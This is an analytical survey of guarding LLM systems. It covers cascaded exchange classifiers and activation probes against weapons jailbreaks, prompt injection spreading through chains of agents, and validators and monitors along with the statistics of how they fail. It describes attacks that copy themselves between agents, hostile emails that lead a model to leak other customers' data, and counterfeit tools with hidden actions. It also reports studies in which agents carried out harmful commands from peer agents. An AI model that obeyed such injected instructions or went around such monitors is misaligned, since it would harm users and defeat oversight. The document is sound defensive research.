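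### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put two exchange classifiers, a smaller and a larger one, in a cascade like CodeShield's. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing but does not cause a refusal, so the researchers could set that stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

The first stage costs about a third as much per exchange as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

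1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.433 units,

and the first stage accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 77% of it. Running the larger classifier on everything would cost 1 unit, or about 2.3 times as much. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software.

The cascade had 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as the single exchange classifier. No participant in the bounty programme found one method that got the system to answer every question in similar detail to an unguarded model. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty results therefore show how hard the system was for that group to break in the time they spent, and a better-equipped attacker could still succeed.

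The first stage already accounts for most of the cost, so sending fewer exchanges to the second stage would save little more. The researchers needed a much cheaper first stage.

### Reusing the model's own calculations

As a language model reads or writes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability. If a is the list of activations at token t, w the list of weights and b the constant, then

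score(t) = w · a(t) + b

probability(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score(t))).

A score of zero means a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The guarded model calculates the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe using every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

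A single odd token can produce a high score, so the researchers smooth the scores. During training, they average the scores of the latest 16 tokens. In use, they keep a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number. Harmful content usually produces high scores for many tokens in a row, so it still raises the average, while an isolated peak mostly disappears.

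Training the probe is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations may open with the same harmless sentences before one of them moves on to weapons. In ordinary training, the opening would be labeled harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would learn to give it a probability of harm near 50%. The researchers therefore give more weight to tokens with high scores. The probe then receives little penalty for rating the opening as harmless in both conversations, but a large penalty for confidently flagging text in the harmless one.

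On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe performed better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger second-stage one. Combining the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two classifiers. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the best weights for the combination on the same data they used to test it, which could exaggerate the gain, although equal weights did almost as well. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

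The final system uses the probe as the first stage of the cascade and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. If the probe's own computation is ignored, average computation falls from 0.433 units to 0.055, consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction the researchers report.

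### What the numbers support

The results for the four systems are as follows. The cost column sets the rebuilt older system at 100.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
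| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

The reduction in cost is the clearest result. The improvement in security is less certain because the last three rates are based on only two, five and one discoveries. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in the last system's 198,000 queries. If discoveries were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three systems that read whole exchanges had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 0.0081 per thousand. This combined rate is less than half the older system's and is better evidence for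 exchange classifiers than any single row.

The conditions also changed between tests. The classifiers guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters more than the model behind it. Before testing the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria. The higher reward and extra information probably made the later tests harder for the systems to withstand, so the comparison may understate how much the newer designs improved, but nobody measured the effect.

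Anthropic found that the final system refused 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The rebuilt older system refused 0.073%, so the final system's rate was about a third lower. The researchers also contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers, which suggests a reduction of almost 90%, but the 2025 figure came from a different set of rules and a sample of only 5,000 conversations. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused less than the final system.

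A refusal rate is also only an approximation of the false positive rate, because some of the refused requests may have deserved refusal. The two are probably close on a service where almost nobody asks about weapons. Neither rate measures precision, the share of flagged exchanges that were dangerous, because precision also depends on how rare attacks are.

All of these tests concern questions about weapons. The researchers did not test whether the classifiers catch insecure code, unrestricted queries or tool calls that send data to the wrong person. Weapons instructions have a recognisable subject, but an email to the wrong address may look exactly like one to the right address. Someone could write a constitution for tool calls and train a classifier from it, but the classifier's input would still have to include whose order was involved. The identity check on C's query handles that case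 more reliably.

### What an orchestrator can use without activations

A company that calls a model through an outside service normally receives only text, so it cannot train a probe on that model. It can train one on an open model that it runs on its own machines. The other parts of Anthropic's design need only text or scores.

The exchange check is the easiest to adopt, because the shop can send a guard both B's reply and the text that influenced it. In a chain, that text should include the original email, because the summary B receives from A may have left out the sentence that explains "the blue option". The software could use provenance labels to identify which earlier texts to include. The guard would then also read the attacker's words, which might influence its verdict. If the software accepts only "allowed" or "not allowed" from the guard, the attacker can at worst gain a wrong approval.

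The shop could also build a cascade from two open guards, with a small one for every reply and gpt-oss-safeguard for the suspicious ones. The larger guard would be slow, but most customers would never wait for it. The recall of such a cascade is

share of unsafe outputs the first guard escalates × share of those the second guard flags.

If each guard catches 90% of the unsafe replies it sees, the cascade catches 81%. The first guard's threshold should therefore be much lower than if that guard blocked replies by itself. If both guards return scores, the shop can also average them for the escalated replies, preferably using guards from different developers, which are less likely to make the same errors.

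The shop can choose the final threshold as Cunningham and colleagues did, by first deciding how many false alarms it can accept. For most of their comparisons, they set the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The shop would do better to use its own past replies, but it needs a large sample. At a rate of 0.1%, 5,000 harmless replies would produce only about five false alarms, so the true rate could easily be half or twice the measured rate.

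Finally, the shop should test the software around the guard as well as the guard itself. It could take a reply that the guard is certain to flag, send it through the complete service in both held and streaming modes, and record everything that reaches the browser. Such a test would have exposed the error that released 128 extra tokens, which measuring the classifier's accuracy could not have found.

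## Experiments on chains of several models

The shop's handoffs from A to B and from B to C are harder to guard than the query or the reply, because another model receives them. Several experiments have measured how far hostile instructions spread between models and how well different validators stop them.

### How an instruction passes from model to model

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) reports an early experiment in which a hostile instruction told each agent in a chain to pass the instruction on. One agent read the instruction in an email, a PDF or a web page, then passed its work to others, such as a strategist, an editor and a writer. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 360 combinations of a user request and an attack, and checked whether the last agent produced the harmful content.

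The attack's success rate was about 20% lower when agents saw only part of their predecessors' history. In that case, the attack ended if a single agent dropped the hostile text, whereas the text stayed in view when every agent saw all earlier messages. With partial history, an instruction that did not copy itself rarely got past two agents. The shop should therefore send C only what it needs to write the query, even though a guard classifier works better with the whole history.

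The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5, which more often garbled the instruction or failed to act on it. In a second experiment, between 10 and 50 GPT-4o agents chatted in random pairs, one of which was compromised at the start. The instruction reached every agent in about 5 turns with 10 agents and in about 11 turns with 50. It spread this way only when it also influenced the importance score that a model gave each memory. Otherwise, it soon died out.

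*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports similar tests on current models. Hostile content infected at least one other assistant in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, but how far it spread after that also varied by model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the infection rate was 0.98 for the attacker's goal alone and 0.71 for the goal together with the instruction to spread it, because agents often reworded that instruction. In 12 larger runs with 30 agents each, agents infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and a few agents did most of the spreading.

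These averages give a rough idea of what a validator must achieve to contain an outbreak. If each infected agent infects R others, and a validator blocks a share c of those infections, the new average is R × (1 − c). The outbreak shrinks when this is below 1, which requires

c > 1 − 1/R.

To contain the spread, the validator must block about 23% of infections for R = 1.3 and about 52% for R = 2.1. It needs higher recall than this if an infected agent can try the same neighbour repeatedly. Containment is also of little use to the shop. A validator that blocks 60% of infections could protect a large network but still let 40% of hostile emails get from A to B, where one may be enough to do harm.

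*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tests an attack on an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, an agent framework in real use. The full attack succeeded in 63% of attempts. Written warnings in the prompt helped only partly, while temporary sandboxes that could not change an agent's permanent settings reduced the full attack's success rate to zero in those tests. A filter on commands could stop the damage but leave the agent infected and still passing the instruction to others. If the shop blocks one of C's queries as hostile, it should therefore also discard the summary and plan that led to it.

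### Why models believe other models

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful command when another agent asked for it, with no prompt injection or other trick. The researchers kept the rest of the setup the same so that only trust between agents could explain the result. They suggest that models apply different security policies to other agents than to people.

Part of the reason is probably that developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly in conversations with users, and a message from another agent looks different. It also looks like a step in a job that someone has already approved. The shop tells model B to act on A's summaries, so B would do its job badly if it challenged each one. A's summary also rewrites a stranger's demand in ordinary business language, which removes clues that might have led B to flag the request.

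Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, identify the failure to separate instructions from data as a more basic cause. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that models also rely too much on other agents' opinions, even when these contradict the model's own knowledge, and make little use of an agent's track record. A model may therefore keep trusting an agent that has repeatedly been wrong.

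By contrast, in the money games of *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), most models sent more money to humans than to other agents. Sending money is a different decision from carrying out a colleague's request, and the models are old. Still, the result suggests that models do not trust a message simply because a machine wrote it. The working relationship may matter more. If so, telling B that a summary comes from another model would not make B much more careful.

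### Marking where a message came from

Lee and Tiwari proposed a marker of this kind, called LLM Tagging. Software labels each agent's response so that the next agent can distinguish it from the user's request. The label's effect still depends on how the receiving model interprets it. They found that neither tagging nor existing defences stopped the spread on their own, but that combining them worked well.

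Ordinary software can enforce a stronger mark on messages between agents. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system of six agents that analyses company filings. Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of its origin, its task and every contributor. The receiving agent quarantines unsigned messages before they reach its model.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B with 50 hostile texts for each of 14 types of attack, and reported the worst result for each type. Signing reduced the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. It made no difference to attacks through documents and tool results, which still succeeded 43% of the time.

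A signature proves who sent a message but not where its content came from. If model A faithfully summarises a hostile email and signs the summary, the signature is valid. The fall to 2.8% therefore probably depends on how the test introduced its hostile messages, and the shop should not expect the same result. The record of contributors would be more useful to the shop because it would list the email. The shop would still need a policy for acting on that record, as with provenance labels.

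Paul and Nandy also added a filter at each agent's boundary, limits on each agent's tools, and a monitor for unusual communication. The filter checks each message's structure and length and uses a small classifier to find instructions in what should be data. It reduced the success rate of attacks through documents and tools to 9.5%, with a false positive rate of 2.3%. Together, the four defences added 225 milliseconds to a 15-message job that had taken 4.8 seconds. Paul and Nandy report that the defences lowered the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, although their results for the separate categories imply about 3.2%. They used a fixed set of attacks and warn that an attacker who adapts to the defences may do better.

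### Finding anomalies in who talks to whom

Another kind of validator looks at the whole network of agents. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, distinguish attackers from infected agents, which were honest until an attacker persuaded them. The distinction matters because an infected agent can go on spreading a false claim after the attacker has gone. The system decides as follows:

1. Software draws a graph in which each agent is a point and each line shows who sends messages to whom.
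2. It converts every message into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. For each agent it records the latest embedding, the change since the previous round and the average so far.
3. A neural network combines these numbers with those of the agent's neighbours and estimates two probabilities, one that the agent is an attacker and one that it is infected.
4. An infection has to come from a neighbour. If an agent seems infected but has no suspicious neighbour, the software either clears it or flags the neighbour most likely to be responsible.
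5. The software replaces attackers with copies of a trusted agent and has a language model rewrite the replies of infected agents.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B. The agents discussed each task for three rounds, and the table gives the percentage that ended with a wrong or harmful output in randomly connected networks.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard | Qwen3, no defence | Qwen3, INFA-Guard |
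|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims, common-sense questions | 59.3 | 23.3 | 79.3 | 13.4 |
| Misleading claims, academic questions | 41.0 | 15.0 | 58.3 | 20.0 |
| Misleading claims, school mathematics | 18.0 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| Hostile instructions through tools | 67.5 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3 | 6.1 | 44.0 | 8.7 |

INFA-Guard also did well when the agents formed a chain, a tree or a star, in which one central agent connects the others. In networks of 20 and 50 agents, it kept the rate at about 9%, compared with 21% and 17% without a defence. It used 7% to 9% more tokens. A competing system, AgentSafe, did better against tool attacks on Qwen3, with a rate of 0.3%.

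Some of the drop in the error rate on quiz questions may come from GPT-4o answering the questions correctly itself, rather than from detecting attacks. The rewriting step used GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, and its prompt asked for the correct answer. This would not help when the answer depends on facts the model has no access to, such as whether a customer's phone arrived broken.

The method also needs labelled examples of attacks and at least one round of conversation before it can assess any model. Waiting for a round is practical in a long discussion, but the shop's database runs C's query the first time it arrives. The shop also has only three models, so the graph to search for anomalies is very small.

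### Estimating a message's effect before delivery

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before the receiving agent gets it. The researchers argue that small local changes can have a large combined effect. In a six-agent trial, an attack changed no agent's numerical state by more than 3%, but changed the combined state by 52%. The 52% figure depends on how the researchers combined the states, so it does not mean that half of the system's work went wrong.

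SAIGuard does not run the agents to see what they would do. It represents each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages as numbers, adds the new message to the receiver's numbers, and passes the result through a small neural network. Each layer of the network stands for one round of conversation. A second network, trained only on normal conversations, then tries to reconstruct the predicted states. It reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. The alarm threshold is

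median error + 3 × 1.4826 × typical distance from the median,

where the software measures both quantities on normal conversations. The factor 1.4826 converts the typical distance into an estimate of the standard deviation. The software flags a message if the error for any agent, or for the system as a whole, is above its threshold.

The main tests used eight GPT-4o-mini agents and three attack instances. The attack success rates below are averages over chain, tree, star and random networks.

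| Attack | No defence | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Messages hijacked on the way | 13.99% | 0.00% |
| Poisoned memory | 51.16% | 3.36% |
| Prompt injection | 19.26% | 8.49% |
| Hostile instructions through tools | 54.06% | 9.62% |

For poisoned memory, the rate ranged from 1.88% in the star network to 5.00% in the random network. The tasks were again mostly questions with known answers, along with tool use. Shi and colleagues also tested two DeepSeek models, a smaller Qwen model, and networks of up to 80 agents, with similarly good results.

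The result for hijacked messages is zero because that attack alters a message between two honest agents, and SAIGuard discards the altered version and asks the sender to write it again. This would not help if model A had faithfully summarised a hostile email, because A would probably write the same summary. The 8.49% for prompt injection is therefore more relevant to the shop. Even that may be optimistic, because the software in the experiment could replace a hostile prompt with a harmless one, whereas the shop has no harmless version of a stranger's email.

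A system that learns what is normal may also flag harmless but unusual messages. SAIGuard's precision was 98% in the poisoned-memory test, but attacks were common in that test. In a support service, most unusual messages would come from customers with rare problems, not attackers.

### When hostile messages look ordinary

INFA-Guard and SAIGuard both depend on text embeddings. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) found that two older embedding-based filters often fail when malicious messages resemble benign ones. It proposes using the model's confidence as an additional signal.

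A model is confident when one possible next token is far more likely than the others. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the uncertainty at that step is the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens gives an entropy of 0.69, while a choice of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. The software averages only the highest entropies in the message, because most tokens are easy to predict and including them would hide the few uncertain ones. A high average means low confidence. The software can then withhold the message, or attach the confidence score and tell the receiving model to give uncertain messages less weight.

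On academic questions, attacks lowered the accuracy of a group of Llama-3.1-8B agents from 65.0% to 38.8%, and the confidence signal raised it to 52.7%. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 64.5%, and the signal raised it to 71.9%. The signal weakens as the conversation continues, because honest agents repeat the false claim and become uncertain too. Without early filtering, its score for telling attackers from honest agents fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third (0.5 is chance). Dense networks made this worse. By the final round, attacks succeeded 48% of the time when every agent could talk to every other, compared with 18% in a chain.

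The attackers in this experiment were models instructed to argue for a wrong answer, which may lower the probabilities they assign to certain words. Model A has no such instruction when it copies a request from an email, so its summary could be hostile and still have high token probabilities. Like constrained decoding, the method also depends on access to these probabilities, which some outside services don't supply.

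### A correct result can hide a forbidden action

Checking only the last output in a chain misses anything that happened at earlier steps. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang et al., 2026) studied this with agents that choose third-party programs. It started from a real case in which someone copied OpenAI's tool for removing personal information from text, published the copy on Hugging Face, and made it load software that steals data.

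In each trial, an agent received an ordinary request, such as removing names from a document, and a choice of three programs with similar names. All three produced the same correct result, but one, the counterfeit, also did something the task did not allow, such as sending data out, reading an unrelated file or writing outside its folder. The agent could read the code before running it, and no text told it to misbehave. One test oracle checked the result, and another recorded what the program did inside a sandbox.

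In the first study, all 180 results were correct, but the agents ran the counterfeit 27 times, all in the 60 trials that listed it first. Across 20 models and five kinds of task, 1,412 of 1,500 trials produced a correct result, and 167 of those results came from the counterfeit. A validator that sees only the request and the result cannot tell these runs from honest ones. If honest and compromised runs were equally common, it would be right at most half the time, no better than guessing.

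Seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never ran the counterfeit program when they had a choice. When it was the only program available, they ran it in 55 of 175 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol ran it in 3 of its 25 trials, and Kimi K3 in 14 of 25. An orchestrator usually gives its model only one tool for each job, so the model's judgment would protect it less than the trials with a choice suggest.

Telling agents to compare all three programs stopped every failure in one set of 60 matched trials. It worked less well when the harmful code was in a file that the program imported, and on two unfamiliar tasks it made almost no difference (25 failures in 60 trials, compared with 26). The logs caught what the agents missed, because they recorded which program ran and what it did. Suppose model B uses a downloaded program to shrink the photo of a customer's broken phone. The shop could use the following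 records and checks:

| Hidden action | Record that reveals it | Check that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The program sends the photo to a stranger | Its network connections | A sandbox without network access |
| It reads another customer's file | The files it opened | Access to this photo only |
| It changes files elsewhere | The files it wrote | Write access to one temporary folder |
| It is not the program the shop approved | A hash, or digital fingerprint, of the code that ran | Comparison with the approved hash before it runs |

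Xu and colleagues tested single agents, but the same problem can occur in a chain, where B could send Ana a correct reply even though C's query had read every customer's orders. To detect this, the shop would have to record each model's input, output and tool calls under the same conversation number, and compare what C read with what Ana's request required. These records only show the damage afterwards, while the checks can prevent it.

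### How closely laboratory chains resemble commercial ones

In the tests of INFA-Guard, SAIGuard and the confidence signal, several agents running on the same model mostly discussed a question with a known answer, and the researchers then checked the majority's answer. The shop's models each do a different job, so if A misleads B, no other agent can outvote B. But an attacker in a discussion has several rounds to persuade the others, while an email passes through the shop's chain once. The success rates in a product like the shop's could therefore be higher or lower than in these tests.

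The attacker in these discussions also usually controls one or more agents from the start, whereas the shop's attacker controls only an email. That is closer to the experiments of Lee and Tiwari and of Paul and Nandy, but those used models that are now old, as did most of the tests of validators. *Share-Borne AI Virus* has more current results on spread, though from simulated groups, and *SINGED* has more current results on hidden actions, though from single agents. Together, the experiments give good reason to expect that a hostile instruction can cross a handoff between current models. They provide much less evidence of how often a particular validator would stop it in a commercial chain.

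Another difference is that a researcher owns the whole chain and can read every message, replace an agent or have another rewrite its message, while the shop cannot do this inside another company's service. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent at one company can exploit the default trust of an agent at another. Hostile content can also spread between agents that have never exchanged a message, for example when someone adds a harmful tool to a public registry that both use. A company that has carefully checked its own agents would still be exposed, and a graph of which agents message each other would not show that route.

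## Measuring whether validation works

Published scores can help an orchestrator decide which validators to try. Most come from testing a single validator on test data full of attacks, while the shop sees few attacks and checks several outputs for each email. The shop therefore has to adjust the scores for its own conditions, then run its own tests.

### Two classifiers with almost the same score

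Meta's set of validators, which includes CodeShield, also contains PromptGuard, a small classifier that looks for jailbreak attempts in users' messages and in text from tools. The shop could run it on customers' emails or on the rows that the database returns to model B. Chennabasappa and colleagues report these results for English text:

| Classifier | AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Time per check |
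|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.98 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the area below the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

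AUC can hide poor performance at the false positive rates an orchestrator can accept, which are rarely above about 1%. It gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so a classifier could catch no attacks at rates up to 1% and still have an AUC of almost 0.99. PromptGuard 1 has a slightly higher AUC than the larger PromptGuard 2, but in Meta's test it missed nearly four fifths of the attacks when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless texts.

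Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) found a similar reversal in *From Detection to Decision*, which compared GPT-5.5 as a judge with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for decisions. GPT-5.5 had the higher AUC (0.897 against 0.871), but at a 1% false positive rate it caught 8.4% of attacks and Jev caught 12.5%. An orchestrator should therefore compare classifiers at the false positive rate it will use.

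### The same classifier on other texts

Meta measured PromptGuard's 97.5% recall on a private benchmark. Two other studies tested PromptGuard 2 on different texts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 public datasets, and Lan and colleagues used 47,611 examples from four benchmarks.

| Test | Attacks | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chennabasappa and colleagues | Jailbreaks | 1% | 97.5% |
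| Fomin | Jailbreaks | 0.4% | 48.5% |
| Fomin | Instructions planted in outside content | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Lan and colleagues | Mostly instructions planted in outside content | 1% | 1.2% |

Catching 1.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate is hardly better than flagging texts at random. This is partly because Meta designed PromptGuard 2 to detect explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. A planted instruction can also be an ordinary request, as in the hostile email that asks the shop for other customers' recent orders. Meta's figure is therefore a poor guide to whether PromptGuard would catch that email.

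The false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts are used. At its default threshold, the larger PromptGuard 2 flagged 6.8% of the attacks in the eBay test and 10.0% of the harmless texts. Nearly all the harmless texts came from *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes innocent prompts meant to look suspicious. A sample of ordinary customer emails would probably give a lower rate. *PIDS-Bench* also found that changes in a text's structure mainly raise false positives. One of its tests wraps a prompt in JSON to imitate a tool's output. The database rows reach model B in roughly the same form, so a false positive rate measured on plain emails may not hold for the rows.

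Classifiers can also learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. Fomin trained classifiers on a model's activations and measured an AUC of 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts. When he held out a whole dataset for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912. Several of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless texts, and a separate classifier could identify a text's dataset 96.6% of the time. If the shop trained a guard on its own past emails and a downloaded set of attacks, the guard could likewise score well by learning what the shop's emails look like.

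The problem can be worse for validators that examine an agent's actions. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on tool-call records from a synthetic benchmark and tested them on records from AgentDojo. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. One of these designs had reached 0.996 when trained and tested only on AgentDojo.

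A guard's training data sometimes includes texts from the test set. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a recall of 0.999 on Russian prompt injections but warns that the guard was trained on part of the test set, so the figure is not an independent estimate. An orchestrator can avoid this overlap by writing some of its own test cases and keeping them private.

### What happens when attacks are rare

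Suppose the shop's models make a million handoffs in a year and 100 of them contain attacks. Even if the larger PromptGuard 2 performs as well as it did in Meta's test, it will catch about 97 attacks and flag 1% of the 999,900 safe outputs, or 9,999. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that contain attacks, will be about 1%. PromptGuard 1 would raise the same number of false alarms but catch only 21 attacks, for a precision of about 0.2%.

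If an employee needs two minutes for each flagged output, reviewing PromptGuard 2's flags takes about 340 hours, or 3.5 hours for each attack caught. This may be worthwhile if an attack would expose every customer's orders, but the reviewer would have to stay alert through about a hundred false alarms for each real attack.

The following formula converts a test result to any rate of attack:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = (recall ÷ false positive rate) × (attacks ÷ safe outputs).

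If one in 10,000 handoffs is an attack, a classifier must be about 10,000 times as likely to flag an attack as a safe output for half of its flags to be correct. With a recall of 97.5%, this requires a false positive rate of about 0.01%, one hundredth of the rate in Meta's comparison.

Published tests rarely show this effect. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. The test sets that mixed safe and unsafe examples were between 16% and 86% unsafe, and no study varied that share. In Abbasi and colleagues' own experiments, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many harmless sessions resembled attacks.

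They also tested AlignmentCheck, another of Meta's validators, which asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. Running on an open model, it had an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but its precision would be 9.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks. If only one session in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would produce roughly 1,900 false alarms for each attack detected.

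One remedy is to use the classifier only where an attack could do serious harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns impersonation and similar fraud, recommends checks at high-value decisions because attacks make up a larger share of the cases checked there. Suppose 20,000 of the shop's million handoffs lead to a replacement or an outgoing message, and these include 80 of the 100 attacks. If PromptGuard 2 performed as it did in Meta's test, the shop would catch 78 attacks with 199 false alarms, for a precision of 28%. The other 20 attacks would go unchecked, so this makes sense only if they can do little damage.

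Low precision is also easier to accept when a flag has only minor consequences. If the shop just answers a flagged email with a fixed reply form instead of free text, 9,999 false alarms may bother almost nobody.

### False alarms along a chain

False alarms add up when every handoff has its own check. If each check has a 1% false positive rate and errors are independent, the shop would interrupt 4.9% of legitimate tasks over its 5 handoffs. A service with 20 handoffs would interrupt 18.2%. Keeping the total at 1% over 20 handoffs would require a false positive rate of about 0.05% per check.

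In practice, validators may tend to flag the same harmless texts, so together they flag fewer than they would if their errors were independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model. The safeguards were a guard classifier, two probes, two text filters, an instruction that encouraged refusal, and a method that took a majority vote over several altered versions of the prompt. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard, compared with the 81 expected from independent errors.

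However, the assembled system refused 83. It refused 23 prompts that every safeguard had allowed when tested alone. On a larger set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger unnecessary refusals, it refused 398 of 400. Some safeguards changed the model's instructions or the prompt, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone. The shop could have a similar problem if one validator rewrites model A's summary before another checks it. Adding up the validators' separate scores would not reveal this, so the shop has to run ordinary requests through the whole chain.

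### Whether validators miss the same attacks

Suppose three validators check each reply, and each validator misses 20% of unsafe replies. If their errors are independent, 0.8% of unsafe replies get past all three (0.2³). If they always miss the same replies, 20% get through, the same as with one validator.

For two validators with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

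where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 20%, the result is 4% at a correlation of 0, about 12% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.

Combined safeguards can block far fewer attacks than their separate results suggest. In one set of experiments, an automated attack rewrote its prompts in fluent English. A guard classifier cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but with each of the other six safeguards alone, the rate was between 65% and 75%. An engineer who assumed those six were independent might multiply their rates and expect 14% of attacks to succeed against all six together, but the measured rate was 57%.

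Multiplying the rates fails partly because five of the six safeguards did almost nothing against this attack, so their rates mostly reflect how often the unprotected model complied. Counting the harmful requests that got past all six safeguards in separate tests gave a better prediction, 47%, but it was still too low. The guard classifier let through 19% of attacks from a different automated attacker, so its 3% rate does not hold for every attack.

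Some harmful requests also succeed more easily than others, whatever the safeguard. The average correlation between pairs of the six weaker safeguards was 0.585, close to the 0.620 between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. The experiment shows that an orchestrator cannot treat the safeguards' errors as independent, but it does not show that the safeguards share a particular weakness. These results come from old models and requests for harmful content, so the exact correlations may not apply to the shop's handoffs.

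The more recent *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, which reads text, and Latent Guard, which reads a model's activations. Llama-3-8B answered 366 harmful requests that used a persuasive justification and that both guards had allowed. Gemma-3-12B answered 411 and Qwen3-8B answered 568. A second guard that works in a different way can therefore share many of the first one's misses.

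An orchestrator might instead ask several language models to vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges. The number of independent judges that would provide the same information is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Using models from different developers only partly prevents shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were about as useful as two independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among individually accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and specialised decision models, so combining the two in a cascade helped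 little. All three papers studied judgments of text quality, logic or general questions, so guards that look for attacks may behave differently.

The evidence is mixed. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five models search security logs for signs of an attack and found that their false alarms rarely overlapped. An orchestrator could therefore avoid many false alarms by requiring two models to agree before it interrupts a task. But this result covers only false alarms, and there are many ways to misread a harmless log. The models may still miss the same well-disguised attack, and requiring agreement would let through any attack that only one of them notices.

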